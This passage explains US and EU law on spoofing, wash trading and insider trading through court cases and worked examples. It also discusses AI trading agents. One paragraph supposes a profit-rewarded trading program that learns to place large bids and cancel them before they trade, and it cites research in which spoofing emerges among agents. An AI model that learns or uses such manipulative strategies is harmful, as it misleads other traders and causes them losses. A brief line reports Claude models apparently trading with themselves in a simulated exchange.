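Coscia never admitted that he intended to cancel his large orders. His defense was that they were real orders that anyone could have accepted. The court relied on several kinds of evidence:

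- **His instructions.** Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms.
- **The rules for canceling.** The programs withdrew the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when any part of them traded, or when the small order had traded completely.
- **The fills.** On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of the small orders traded, against 0.08 percent of the large ones. On a second exchange, the Intercontinental Exchange, the figures were about 52 percent and 0.5 percent.
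- **Time on display.** Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.
- **Size.** His average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from roughly 0.9 to 2.6.

The instructions matter most because they are direct evidence of what the orders were for. Without them, a defense lawyer could find an innocent use for most of the canceling rules. Honest firms also put time limits on orders. A market maker who has just bought 5 of the 50 contracts she bid for may withdraw the rest, because a sudden seller can mean that the price is about to fall. Canceling a large bid because a small offer has sold is harder to explain, since a market maker who has just sold 5 contracts normally has slightly more reason to buy.

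The difference between how often a trader cancels small and large orders is much better evidence of spoofing than the overall cancellation rate. An official of the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders usually place orders of about the same size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader the official's team examined in that period who canceled small and large orders at completely different rates.

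According to the opinion, Coscia accounted for 96 percent of all cancellations of Brent crude oil futures orders on the Intercontinental Exchange over two months. That figure looks wrong, because he placed fewer than 32,000 orders on that exchange. It probably refers to a narrower group of orders.

Coscia's explanations did not help him. He told the CFTC that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. When asked why his programs canceled the large orders when they were likely to trade, but not the small ones, he said "that's just how it was programmed". At trial he added that canceling the large orders reduced his risk. It did reduce the risk that those orders would trade, but a trader who places a genuine order usually wants it to trade.

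Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that the jury could rely on the evidence as a whole. The appeals court asked only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, so its opinion does not set a fill rate below which a trader is guilty.

### Stop-loss, fill-or-kill and iceberg orders

Coscia pointed out that exchanges allow several kinds of orders that traders expect to cancel or that conceal how much they want to trade. A stop-loss order sells a contract once its price reaches a chosen level, and the trader may well cancel it if the price never gets there. The exchange cancels a fill-or-kill order unless it can trade in full immediately. He also cited iceberg orders, which display only part of their full size.

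The court answered that traders design these orders to trade if certain conditions arise, while Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading. Someone who places a fill-or-kill order for 50 contracts hopes to get all 50 and accepts cancellation if the order can't be filled, whereas Coscia planned to cancel from the start.

Ripple also says that honest traders cancel "only following a condition" that arises after they place an order. That is less helpful by itself, because Coscia's programs waited for conditions too. A footnote explains that he intended to cancel the large orders in every case, and the conditions only determined when. A fill-or-kill order also never waits in the order book, so it can't create a false impression of demand there, though the court did not rely on this practical difference.

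### The JPMorgan traders and spoofing as fraud

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan and placed their orders by hand, so there was no programmer to testify about their instructions. At their trial, a finance expert examined 100 episodes in which they had orders on both sides of the market. The fill rate was 79.11 percent for Smith's genuine orders and 0.18 percent for his suspected spoof orders. For Nowak, the rates were 90.11 and 0.22 percent. Episodes chosen for a trial may not be typical, but according to Kirsch, the two men's broader trading showed the same pattern.

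Three former coworkers supplied much of the evidence about what the orders were for. They admitted that they had spoofed too, and described sitting near Smith or Nowak and watching them do it. Some of the most telling testimony was about how Smith reacted when a large order traded. One coworker remembered him complaining that other traders were "hitting" him, and another saw him throw his glasses at the screen. A trader who wanted the order filled, like the market maker in the oil example, would have welcomed the trade.

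Prosecutors also produced chat messages in which the traders discussed what they really wanted to buy or sell, and matched those messages to large orders that the traders placed on the opposite side of the market and quickly canceled. Before a compliance review, Nowak told a colleague, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade."

Smith and Nowak argued that prosecutors had shown only a conditional intent, which was to cancel their large orders if the orders on the other side traded. Some honest traders have such an intent. For example, someone equally happy to buy 50 contracts at one price or sell 50 at another may place both orders and cancel the one that remains after the other trades. Kirsch accepted that a person with a conditional intent to trade lacks the intent to cancel that spoofing requires. But Kirsch wrote that waiting for the genuine order to trade before canceling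 is "the whole point of spoofing," and the jury had already heard the defendants' argument and rejected it.

In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of both men and of a third trader, Christopher Jordan. It held that spoofing violates the federal laws against wire fraud and commodities fraud as well as the specific ban on spoofing. The traders had argued that fraud requires a lie about an essential part of the bargain, and that anyone who traded with them got the contract they expected at the agreed price. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected this limit a few months earlier, in *Kousisis v. United States*. A person can commit fraud by using an important falsehood to trick someone into a deal, even if the victim suffers no economic loss. In spoofing, the falsehood is implied, because other traders take the order as a sign that someone wants to trade when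 the spoofer plans to cancel it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks the decision may be too simple. Anyone who accepted a spoof order would have received a binding contract, which makes it awkward to call the order a false statement. The firm also points to an earlier case in which another appeals court held that a hidden purpose did not make otherwise lawful trades fraudulent. The firm is right that the orders were binding, but I don't think this is enough for the traders' argument to succeed.

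The losses usually fell on people who traded with the small orders, at prices the large orders had shifted, not on those who accepted the large orders.

Treating spoofing as fraud lets the law reach conduct that the specific ban doesn't easily cover. Jordan's trading at JPMorgan and then Credit Suisse ended in August 2010, a month after Congress passed the ban as part of Dodd-Frank, and his employers' policies did not yet mention spoofing by name. He told an FBI agent that he had placed large orders to mislead the market, intending to cancel them, but that he "did not think what he was doing was wrong". The trial judge kept that last remark from the jury, and the appeals court agreed. Like a person who structures deposits today, Jordan could be guilty without knowing that his conduct was illegal.

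### Where proof failed: the Flotron acquittal

In April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, who ran the precious metals desk at the Swiss bank UBS, of conspiring to commit commodities fraud through spoofing. It was the first acquittal in a spoofing-related case since the 2010 ban, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Flotron Beats Spoofing Conspiracy Case* (2018).

Prosecutors had trading data and two of Flotron's former subordinates, who had agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. One of them, Mike Chan, said he had learned to spoof by watching over Flotron's shoulder. But neither witness said he and Flotron had explicitly agreed to spoof. Flotron's lawyer told jurors that both witnesses had a motive to say what the government wanted, and he called the rest of the case "prosecution by statistics".

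Emre Carr, a former economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared the two men's trading for the defense, which paid him about $1 million. He found that Chan canceled large orders at twice Flotron's rate and that Flotron was much more successful at getting large orders to trade. A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018) reports that the defense accused prosecutors of having "cherry picked" Flotron's trades. A prosecutor answered that the honest trades proved nothing, comparing them to "the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it."

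The prosecutor had a point, since a trader doesn't have to spoof every day to break the law. But if most of a trader's large orders are genuine, prosecutors need better evidence about the few suspicious ones, because he could have canceled those for ordinary reasons too. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, told Bloomberg that the jury had apparently believed Flotron's explanations for his cancellations. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Ex-Trader's Acquittal Shines Spotlight On Evidence Of Intent* (2018) saw the verdict as a warning about bringing such cases without more direct evidence of intent.

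The jury that acquitted Flotron ruled only on conspiracy, which requires an agreement with someone else, so the verdict doesn't mean the jury thought he had never spoofed. The judge had dismissed six other charges, including spoofing itself, because prosecutors should have brought them in Chicago, where the trades took place. The jury in Smith and Nowak's trial also acquitted on conspiracy, but it convicted both men of spoofing and fraud. That jury reported a deadlock after a week of deliberation, so the case was not easy even with much stronger evidence.

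### The European rule looks at the signal

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines market manipulation first by an order's effect. Placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. A trader can defend herself by showing that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators have formally accepted. The article specifically mentions placing and canceling orders by algorithm, including orders that start or strengthen a price trend.

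This definition doesn't depend on whether the trader intended to cancel. In the oil example, a European regulator could begin with the large bid, its effect on the price and its quick withdrawal, and could act without first proving that the trader planned to cancel. The rule also covers shares, which the US ban does not.

The European approach makes it easier to bring a regulatory case, but intent still matters in practice. The market maker's bid gave a true signal because she wanted 50 contracts, while the trader's gave a false one, and a regulator that sees only the four events in the table can't tell them apart. The European Commission's list of manipulative practices describes spoofing partly in terms of orders that the trader does not intend to execute. A separate directive covers criminal penalties and requires member states to punish serious manipulation when someone commits it intentionally.

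### AI agents that write or learn a trading strategy

An AI agent that writes trading software for a customer may be in Park's position. If the customer asks for large bids that disappear whenever they are about to trade, and says they are meant to push up the price of something else, the agent should refuse to build the program because it has been told what the orders are for. A request for ordinary market-making software gives it no such reason to refuse, even though that software will also cancel most of its orders.

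A program that learns by trial and error might arrive at the same strategy without anyone asking for it. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) warn in *The Agentic Regulator* that trading agents can learn manipulative strategies as they compete and adapt, and present a case study in which spoofing emerges among several agents. Suppose a developer rewards a program only for profit. The program earns slightly more when it displays a large bid while selling, and loses money when that bid trades, so training teaches it to place large bids and cancel them before they trade. Coscia's jury could consider what he had told Park, but this developer gave no comparable instruction. A developer who notices the pattern, understands why it is profitable and keeps the program running may well have the intent that US law requires. One who never checks is at worst reckless, which is not enough for spoofing on the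 CFTC's reading. Whether the program itself could have the intent is unsettled, as it was for the florist's agent. A European regulator could avoid much of this problem under Article 12 by considering whether the program's orders gave a misleading signal.

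## Wash trading: trades that leave the trader's position unchanged

A wash trader trades with himself or with a partner who will reverse the deal, whereas a spoofer hopes that nobody will fill the large order. The market publishes the wash trader's sale and its price, and other people take it as a sign that somebody wanted to buy and somebody else wanted to sell.

### The futures ban and the securities ban

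For futures and swaps, the same section of the law bans both wash sales and spoofing. That section, *Prohibited transactions* in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to offer, enter into or confirm a "wash sale", a fictitious sale or an "accommodation trade", in which one trader helps another by taking the other side of a deal that isn't really competitive. It also bans trades used to report a price that is not genuine. But it neither defines a wash sale nor mentions intent, so the CFTC has had to work out in its own decisions what a trader must have known or intended.

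In a 2000 decision about two brokers, Alfred Piasio and Donald Wilson, the CFTC listed what its lawyers have to prove. They must show a wash result, meaning a purchase and a sale of the same futures contract for the same delivery month at the same or a similar price. They must also show that the customer intended to avoid market risk or price competition. A broker who handled the orders is liable only if he knew, when he took part, that they were designed to do this. Market risk counts as avoided even if some remains, as long as it is too small to have any "practical impact on the transaction at issue".

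Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers wash trading in shares. It applies to someone who trades in order to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading in a security, or of the market for it. A person with that purpose can break the law by making a trade that doesn't change the beneficial owner, the person who gains or loses when the price moves, whatever name is on the account. They can also break it by entering an order knowing that someone has placed, or will place, an opposite order of about the same size, at about the same time and price. The second rule covers two people who own nothing in common but have agreed to trade with each other.

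The two laws can therefore treat the same plan differently. A company might trade with itself only to tidy up its accounts, without caring what other traders think. Intending to avoid risk is enough under the futures law, but under section 9(a)(1) a prosecutor would also have to show that the company wanted to mislead people about the market.

### The tax rule with the same name

Investors usually encounter the term "wash sale" in tax law, where it has a different meaning. Under section 1091 of the tax code, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), an investor who sells shares at a loss can't deduct the loss if she buys substantially identical shares within 30 days before or after the sale.

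Suppose she bought 100 shares at $50, sells them at $40, and buys 100 again two weeks later at $41. She can't deduct the $1,000 loss, whatever her reason for buying again. But she traded with strangers at market prices and had no position for two weeks, so nobody was misled and she has done nothing illegal. An agent that sees "wash sale" on a customer's tax form shouldn't treat it as evidence of manipulation.

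### False volume, false prices and unearned rebates

Many people prefer busy markets because they expect to sell quickly at a fair price. False volume can draw them into a market where the only regular buyer is also the seller. Wash trades can also create false prices. If a token last changed hands at $1.00 and its promoter buys from himself at $1.10, the latest reported price rises 10 percent although nobody else has offered to pay that price.

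Other wash traders want a reward from the exchange. CME Group's *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), the futures exchange's guidance on its Rule 534, describes members of a rebate program who trade back and forth to reach a volume target. Suppose two firms each need 10,000 contracts this month and have traded 8,000. One sells 1,000 contracts to the other and buys them back at the same price. This adds 2,000 contracts to each firm's total and leaves both positions unchanged. If the exchange then takes 10 cents off the fee for each of the 10,000 contracts, each firm saves $1,000, less the cost of the extra trades. The rebate was meant to reward firms for giving other people more chances to trade, which these trades don't do.

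### The same 500 shares, by accident and by arrangement

A trading firm runs two strategies in one stock. Its market-making strategy has an offer to sell 500 shares at $20.02 in the order book. Its index strategy, run by a different team, sends a market order to buy 500 shares because the index it follows has changed. The firm's own offer happens to be first in the queue, so the exchange matches the two orders. The firm has paid itself $10,010 and owns as many shares as before.

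In the other version, a trader at the firm thinks the stock looks too quiet to attract buyers. She asks a colleague to offer 500 shares at $20.02 and then buys them. The exchange receives the same orders at the same times and reports the same trade.

Both are self-matches, but only the arranged one is a wash trade. If the exchange stopped publishing volume, the index team would still need its 500 shares, while the trader would have no reason to call her colleague. The firm holds the evidence that distinguishes the two trades. The index team should have a record of the index change, and the firm can check whether either team could see the other's orders.

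The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, covers unintentional self-trades in Rule 5210, *Publication of Transactions and Quotations*. Under the rule, these are generally genuine transactions, but firms must have procedures to review their trading for a pattern of self-trades from one algorithm or desk, or from related ones, and to prevent it. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit in the firm's system of internal controls.

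A firm can try to rebut this. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) suggests showing that information barriers separate the algorithms, that different people supervise them, or that they otherwise operate independently. But when FINRA proposed the rule, it told the SEC that frequent trades between unrelated algorithms may also raise a presumption that the firm intended those trades.

CME takes a similar view of futures. It allows orders from independent traders at one firm to match by coincidence if each trader acted in good faith, did not arrange the trade and did not know of the other's order. The firm must be able to show that the traders acted independently, and should have rules that keep them from seeing each other's orders. If one person or team runs the algorithms on both sides, CME may treat repeated matches as wash trades once they become "more than incidental".

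Neither FINRA nor CME says how many self-matches are too many, but a rough calculation can show how many to expect by chance. Suppose each of the firm's strategies makes 5 percent of all purchases and 5 percent of all sales in a stock. If buyers and sellers met at random, the index strategy would buy from the market-making strategy in 0.25 percent of the total volume and sell to it in another 0.25 percent. Matches amounting to 0.5 percent of volume would therefore look like chance, but 5 percent would need an explanation. That explanation might be innocent, since a market maker that often has the best offer will sell to almost everyone, including the firm's other strategies.

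### When a trader should have known

Rule 534 applies to anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the purpose of the orders is to avoid a real market position. This standard is easier to meet than the CFTC's requirement that a broker actually knew. In August 2025 CME used it to charge Van Thi Quy, a retail trader in Vietnam, over her trading in soybean and soybean meal futures. CME later suspended her for five years, according to FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years*.

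CME's guidance also describes what the exchange will infer from how traders place their orders. If a trader sends the purchase to one broker and the sale to another, and the orders trade against each other, this looks like an attempt to arrange a wash trade. Giving a broker discretion over the timing or price of both orders may look like an unspoken request to remove the risk. Waiting a few seconds between the orders doesn't necessarily prevent them from matching, because the earlier one may still be in the book.

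Some traders have a good reason to sell and rebuy. In certain contracts, the exchange assigns deliveries of the physical commodity to whoever has held a position longest, so a trader who wants to avoid delivery may replace an old position with a new one. CME allows this as long as both trades are competitive and exposed to the market. The safe way to do it on an electronic exchange is to fill one order completely before entering the other.

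### Mitsubishi's wheat trades

Wilson was a floor broker at the Minneapolis Grain Exchange, and his case shows how much can be inferred from the orders alone. In the summer of 1992, a division of the Japanese company Mitsubishi was short of its profit target and wanted to move profits from the second half of its fiscal year into the first. The division's manager, Kazushig Takao, chose to do this with wheat spreads. Buying a September/December spread means buying wheat for September delivery and selling the same amount for December.

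In Minneapolis, traders agreed only on the difference between the two prices and could then choose the prices themselves fairly freely. Suppose the difference is ten cents. Takao buys the spread, buying September at $3.00 and selling December at $3.10. He also sells the spread, selling September at $3.05 and buying December at $3.15. He makes five cents a bushel on September and loses five cents a bushel on December, and his position is unchanged.

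Mitsubishi placed eleven such pairs of orders through Piasio, its broker at Merrill Lynch, who passed them to Country Hedging, a firm in Minneapolis. The trades lost $20,263, a loss Mitsubishi apparently accepted in order to move the profits.

Takao and his successor testified that they had hoped to make money and knew the trades carried some risk. An administrative judge accepted that the risk was real and dismissed the case, calling Piasio and Wilson "honest and honorable individuals". The CFTC reversed the dismissal. In *Donald W. Wilson, Petitioner, v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Respondent* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the CFTC's finding that Wilson had knowingly taken part in wash sales. It also upheld his six-month suspension and $25,000 penalty.

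Nobody had told Wilson that Mitsubishi wanted to shift profits. The CFTC inferred his knowledge mainly from what he had seen and done in the last eight transactions:

- He received orders to buy and sell the same quantity of the same spread at the same time, with an instruction that the combined loss should not exceed a quarter of a cent a bushel.
- He already suspected that both orders came from one customer.
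- He called out the bid and the offer within seconds of each other, and the traders who bought from him sold him the same quantity.
- He told the exchange that filling only one of the two orders would have exposed him to financial risk.

The quarter-cent limit seems to be the strongest evidence of the customer's purpose. Someone who wants to own wheat cares what the price does after he buys, but this customer wanted to close the position before the price could move. Wilson also changed his method when he received the limit, having filled parts of the two orders at different times in the first three transactions.

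Wilson answered that he had found the orders unusual, asked about them, and relied on Country Hedging to make sure they were proper. The CFTC replied that a floor broker has to judge for himself whether the orders he receives are proper. Country Hedging's clerk had called the exchange's head of regulation, but he asked only whether both prices in a spread had to fall within the day's range, which had nothing to do with wash trading. He was correctly told that they didn't have to.

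### How self-match prevention works

Exchanges offer a tool that prevents most self-matches. CME Group's *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention Functionality* describes how it works for futures. A firm registers an identifier and attaches it to its orders. When a buy order and a sell order with the same identifier could trade with each other, the exchange cancels one of them. Unless the firm chooses otherwise, the exchange cancels the order already in the book and continues processing the new one.

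The stock exchange operator Cboe has offered more choices. According to its 2019 leaflet *Match Trade Prevention*, the setting on the incoming order determines what happens. Suppose the market-making strategy is still offering 500 shares at $20.02, and the index strategy now bids for 800 at the same price.

| Setting on the incoming order | Offer of 500 shares | Bid for 800 shares |
|---|---|---|
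| Cancel newest | Stays in the book | Canceled |
| Cancel oldest | Canceled | Can trade with other sellers |
| Cancel both | Canceled | Canceled |
| Decrement | Canceled | Reduced to 300 |

The exchange doesn't need to know why either strategy is trading. It would block the accidental match of 500 shares as well as the arranged one, and the index strategy would have to buy from someone else. This is a minor inconvenience for an honest firm, and it spares the firm from having to prove later that the match was innocent.

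But the tool depends on the identifiers. It is optional at CME, and at Cboe the trade goes through if either order lacks the right setting or if the firm has put its strategies in separate trading groups. A trader who wants to trade with himself can omit the identifier, though its absence might become evidence against him.

CME's tool also has technical gaps. It doesn't work when the market opens, and it misses trades involving implied orders, which the exchange creates by breaking a spread into its separate months. A firm's order to buy March wheat could therefore match with the March half of its own spread. CME treats these matches as unintentional unless it has evidence to the contrary.

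The tool's most important gap is that it doesn't stop two owners from arranging trades in advance. The CFTC (2013) fined two Illinois traders, Kevin McLaren and Edward Gorman, $200,000 each for prearranging trades in corn futures spreads. They were different people, and CME lets traders use a shared identifier only for accounts with common ownership. The tool also misses someone who buys from one stranger and immediately sells to another at the same price, which CME calls an indirect wash trade if the aim was to avoid risk.

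### Crypto firms that sold trading volume

Crypto traders can open many accounts, or wallets, without showing that they belong to one person. Several firms that called themselves market makers used such accounts to sell wash trading as a service. The founder of one such firm, Gotbit, said in a 2019 interview that he had written code to wash trade tokens so that they would appear on the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap and get onto larger exchanges. According to the Justice Department, his employees explained to prospective clients how using multiple accounts kept the trades from being noticed.

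Prosecutors rarely get such clear evidence of purpose. A market maker who buys and sells all day can say she was trying to earn the difference between her buying and selling prices, but a firm that advertises false volume has already stated the purpose of its trades. CryptoSlate's *Crypto market maker Gotbit and founder sentenced for fraud, manipulation* reported that Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison in June 2025. Another firm, CLS Global, had to pay $428,059, and the court barred it from US crypto markets for three years, according to the Justice Department.

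On March 30, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against ten executives and employees of Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian. The FBI had created several tokens as part of an undercover operation. According to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026), the defendants conspired to inflate the volume and price of tokens and profited by selling them to investors who didn't know about the scheme. Two of the Gotbit employees had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced. Three defendants from Vortex and Contrarian, including both chief executives, had just arrived from Singapore and were in custody. The charges against those who have not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

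The indictments charge wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for each count. Charging wire fraud probably makes the cases simpler, because prosecutors have to prove a scheme to cheat investors, whatever kind of asset a token is. Section 9(a)(1) applies only to securities and the futures ban only to futures, options and swaps, so under either law the defense could dispute whether a token is covered.

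### An agent on both sides of a trade

An agent that runs several strategies for one customer can usually see all their orders. If its index strategy buys the 500 shares that its market-making strategy is offering, the agent can't claim it didn't know that both orders were for the same customer. In futures, CME prohibits an individual from entering an order that he knows, or reasonably should know, will trade against another of his own orders. In shares, the agent's knowledge alone wouldn't make this a wash trade, because section 9(a)(1) also requires a purpose to mislead people. But the broker would still have to prevent a pattern of such trades.

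The agent can avoid the problem by comparing its strategies' orders before sending them. If one wants to sell 500 shares and the other wants to buy 500 for the same account, it can record the change in its own books and send nothing. If it really needs two market trades, it can finish one before starting the other. It should also use self-match prevention, because an agent can lose track of an old order, as Claude models apparently did when they traded with themselves in Nandi and colleagues' simulated exchange.

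A firm might instead give each strategy its own agent. Two copies of one model that share no memory and can't see each other's orders look a lot like two traders who don't communicate. FINRA and CME don't say whether such copies would count as independent. The factors FINRA lists suggest that a shared notes file, or a single supervising agent that reads both sets of orders, would weaken the firm's claim that they are.

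An agent that serves two related customers may know things the exchange doesn't. Suppose a woman asks it to sell 5,000 shares of a thinly traded company at $2.10, and her brother asks it to buy 5,000 at the same price. To the exchange, this looks like an ordinary trade between two owners. It may be, since she may need the money and he may like the company. But if the brother has also written "we'll swap them back on Friday, it just needs to look busy", the agent knows about the agreement and its purpose, and it should refuse both orders.

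Without that message, the agent should ask each customer who owns the account and what the trade is for, without revealing the other's order. CME says that people who accept simultaneous buy and sell orders have a duty to find out whether the accounts have a common owner, and may refuse the orders if they can't be sure. The agent doesn't need to ask whenever two unrelated customers place opposite orders, because that is how markets normally work. If it refers the matter to a compliance officer, it should describe both orders and how the customers are related. Country Hedging's clerk mentioned only the prices and got an answer that didn't help Wilson.

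## Insider trading: dealing while aware of nonpublic information

Insider trading depends mainly on what the trader knew and whether trading on it breached a duty to someone, whereas structuring, spoofing and wash trading depend on what the person was trying to achieve. An employee who buys company shares with her bonus every spring has an innocent purpose, but she can still break the law if she has just read a confidential memo about the company.

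In the United States, knowing nonpublic information isn't enough to make a trade illegal. A man who overhears two strangers on a train discussing a merger can usually buy the shares, because he owes no duty to anyone involved.

### Where the duty comes from

No federal statute defines insider trading in shares. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling securities, and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under it, bans fraud in more detail. Neither mentions inside information, so courts had to explain why someone who trades without saying anything is committing fraud. The Supreme Court held that silence is deceptive only when the trader has a duty to speak.

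Under the classical theory, directors, officers and employees owe that duty to their company's shareholders. They must disclose what they know or abstain from trading, and since they are rarely free to disclose it, they usually have to abstain. This left a large gap for outsiders who owed the shareholders no duty. Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, figured out the names of takeover targets from the documents he handled and bought their shares. In 1980 the Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the shareholders who sold to him.

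The misappropriation theory, which a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), fills much of the gap. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was planning a bid for Pillsbury. According to Quimbee's *United States v. O'Hagan*, he bought Pillsbury shares and call options (rights to buy shares at a set price) while the bid was still secret. An appeals court overturned his conviction because, the SEC Historical Society explains, it found that he owed no duty to Pillsbury. The Supreme Court held that he could still be guilty because he had deceived his own firm and its client, who had trusted him with the information.

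The fraud here is pretending to be loyal to a source while secretly using its information. The Court accepted the odd consequence that a person who tells the source he is going to trade has not deceived it, though he may still be breaching his employment contract or breaking another law.

Rule 10b5-2 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) lists some relationships that create such a duty, including a promise to keep information confidential, a history of sharing confidences, and most close family ties. A separate SEC rule covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders. That rule doesn't require a breach of duty, so the man on the train has to be more careful if the strangers are discussing a tender offer.

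Ignorance of the law helps a defendant a little more here than in structuring. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and a defendant who proves he didn't know about the rule can't go to prison for breaking it.

### Passing the information on

Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, heard from a former officer of an insurance company that the company was a massive fraud. He investigated and told clients, who sold their shares. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared him because his source wanted to expose the fraud and did not personally benefit from the tip. Someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip and the recipient knows, or has reason to know, about the breach. The insider breaches the duty only if he personally benefits.

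The benefit doesn't have to be money. Bassam Salman traded on information that a banker had given to his brother, who passed it to Salman. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court unanimously upheld the conviction, reasoning that giving a secret to a relative who will trade on it is much like trading on it yourself and giving the relative the profits.

An AI agent that mentions a secret merger to the wrong user gets no personal benefit in any ordinary sense. A court might look for a benefit to the company that runs the agent, but no court has decided the question. The user could still be liable for trading on the information if she owes a duty, for instance to the employer whose agent she was using.

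### Which facts are material

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For something that may never happen, such as a merger under discussion, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter.

Suppose a share trades at $20 and a bidder is thinking of offering $30. If the chance of a deal is 40 percent, and the price would otherwise stay at $20, someone who knows about the talks should value the share at about $24, or 20 percent above the market. At a 10 percent chance, the difference is $1, or 5 percent, and most investors would still want to know about the talks. Courts do not apply a fixed percentage, so an agent that reads a vague note about "early conversations" has no formula for deciding whether the note is material.

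### Whether the trader has to use the information

Harvey Pegram, a founder and director of the electronics manufacturer Comptronix, said he wanted to sell 20,000 shares to buy a truck for his son's business. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998), the company's general counsel first approved a sale in August 1989, and Pegram discussed it with his broker on September 1. On September 14 he attended a board meeting where the directors heard that the company might lose its largest customer. He sold his shares between September 19 and 26. On October 6 the company announced that orders were falling, and over the next two trading days the share price dropped from $3.63 to $2.63.

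The SEC argued for a knowing possession test, under which Pegram broke the law if he knew about the customer when he sold, even if he would have sold anyway. Pegram argued for a use test, under which the information must have caused the trade. The judges called the question close and chose the use test. But they held that if the SEC proves possession, this raises an inference that the defendant used what he knew, which he can then rebut. They also reversed the rulings that the lower court had made in Pegram's favor, since a jury might not believe the story about the truck.

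Supporters of the use test argue that section 10(b) punishes fraud, and that a person who would have made the same trade anyway has not taken advantage of anyone. Supporters of the possession test reply that nobody can reliably determine a trader's motives afterward. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York wrote that material information, unlike a loaded weapon, "can not lay idle in the human brain".

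Another argument for the possession test is that insiders can benefit from secret news by canceling a planned sale. If Pegram had learned at the meeting that orders were about to double, he could have lawfully called off the sale, because Rule 10b-5 covers only purchases and sales. A director who makes informal plans to sell and drops them whenever the secret news is good has an advantage over other investors, even if bad news never causes him to sell.

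Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether insider trading requires using inside information or only knowingly possessing it. Nelson (2025), in *Scienter Potentia Est*, describes an employee who sells shares to pay for a house after hearing about a merger that played no part in her decision, and finds that her liability depends on which federal circuit she is in. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires only knowing possession. The Ninth, which covers California, has required prosecutors to prove use. The Seventh and Eleventh presume use, and the Seventh has added that a legitimate purpose does not excuse an illegitimate one alongside it. Nelson wants the Supreme Court to adopt the presumption nationwide, but the Court has never ruled on the question.

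In 2000 the SEC tried to settle the matter with Rule 10b5-1. Under paragraph (b) of the rule (eCFR, *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*), a trade is "on the basis of" information if the trader "was aware" of the information at the time. Critics say the SEC can't use a rule to punish conduct that section 10(b) doesn't treat as fraud. They have had a better chance of persuading judges since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

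The rule doesn't define "aware". According to a commentary on Mondaq, the SEC takes it to cover people who know that the information is material and nonpublic, who consciously avoid knowing, or who are reckless in not knowing.

### The same 2,000 shares, before and after the memo

An accountant at a machinery company has followed one of its suppliers for years and decides to put her bonus into its shares. At 10:00 on Monday she buys 2,000 shares at $20 each. At 10:30 she opens a confidential memo and learns that her employer is about to acquire the supplier for $27 a share. If the deal closes, she will make $14,000.

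Now suppose she opens the memo at 9:30 instead, and at 10:00 places the order she had already decided on. Her broker receives the same order at the same time, she makes the same profit, and her purpose is the same.

In the first version the purchase is lawful. In the second, Rule 10b5-1(b) treats her as trading on the basis of the memo, because she was aware of it and owed her employer a duty not to exploit it. What she would have done without the memo doesn't help her under this rule, though a similar consideration cleared the baker of structuring. In a court that applies the use test, she could try to prove that she would have bought the shares anyway, but that would be hard because she never wrote her decision down.

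The best evidence is probably the employer's record of when she opened the file. Her broker doesn't have it.

### A purchase planned before the memo arrived

The accountant could have protected herself with a written plan. Suppose that on March 2 she adopts a plan to buy 2,000 of the supplier's shares at the market price on April 6. The memo arrives on March 20. Her broker makes the purchase on April 6, when she has known about the merger for more than two weeks. Rule 10b5-1(c)(1) gives her a defense if she can show that she met its conditions:

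- She adopted the plan before she became aware of the merger.
- The plan fixed the amount, price and date, or contained a formula or computer program for determining them. It could also have left these choices to someone else, provided that she had no further influence and the other person did not know about the merger.
- She adopted the plan in good faith, and has acted in good faith since.
- At least 30 days passed before the first trade. Directors and officers of the company whose shares they are trading have to wait at least 90 days, and sometimes up to 120.
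- The purchase followed the plan, and she did not take another position to offset it.
- She had no overlapping plan for the supplier's shares and, because this plan makes only one purchase, had not adopted another single-trade plan in the previous 12 months.

Small differences can cost her the defense.

| What the accountant does | Does the plan protect her? |
|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares on April 6, as planned | Yes |
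| Has the plan buy on March 25 | No, because 30 days have not passed |
| Raises the order to 3,000 shares after reading the memo | No, because the change counts as adopting a new plan |
| Adopts the plan on March 21, the day after reading the memo | No, because she already knew |
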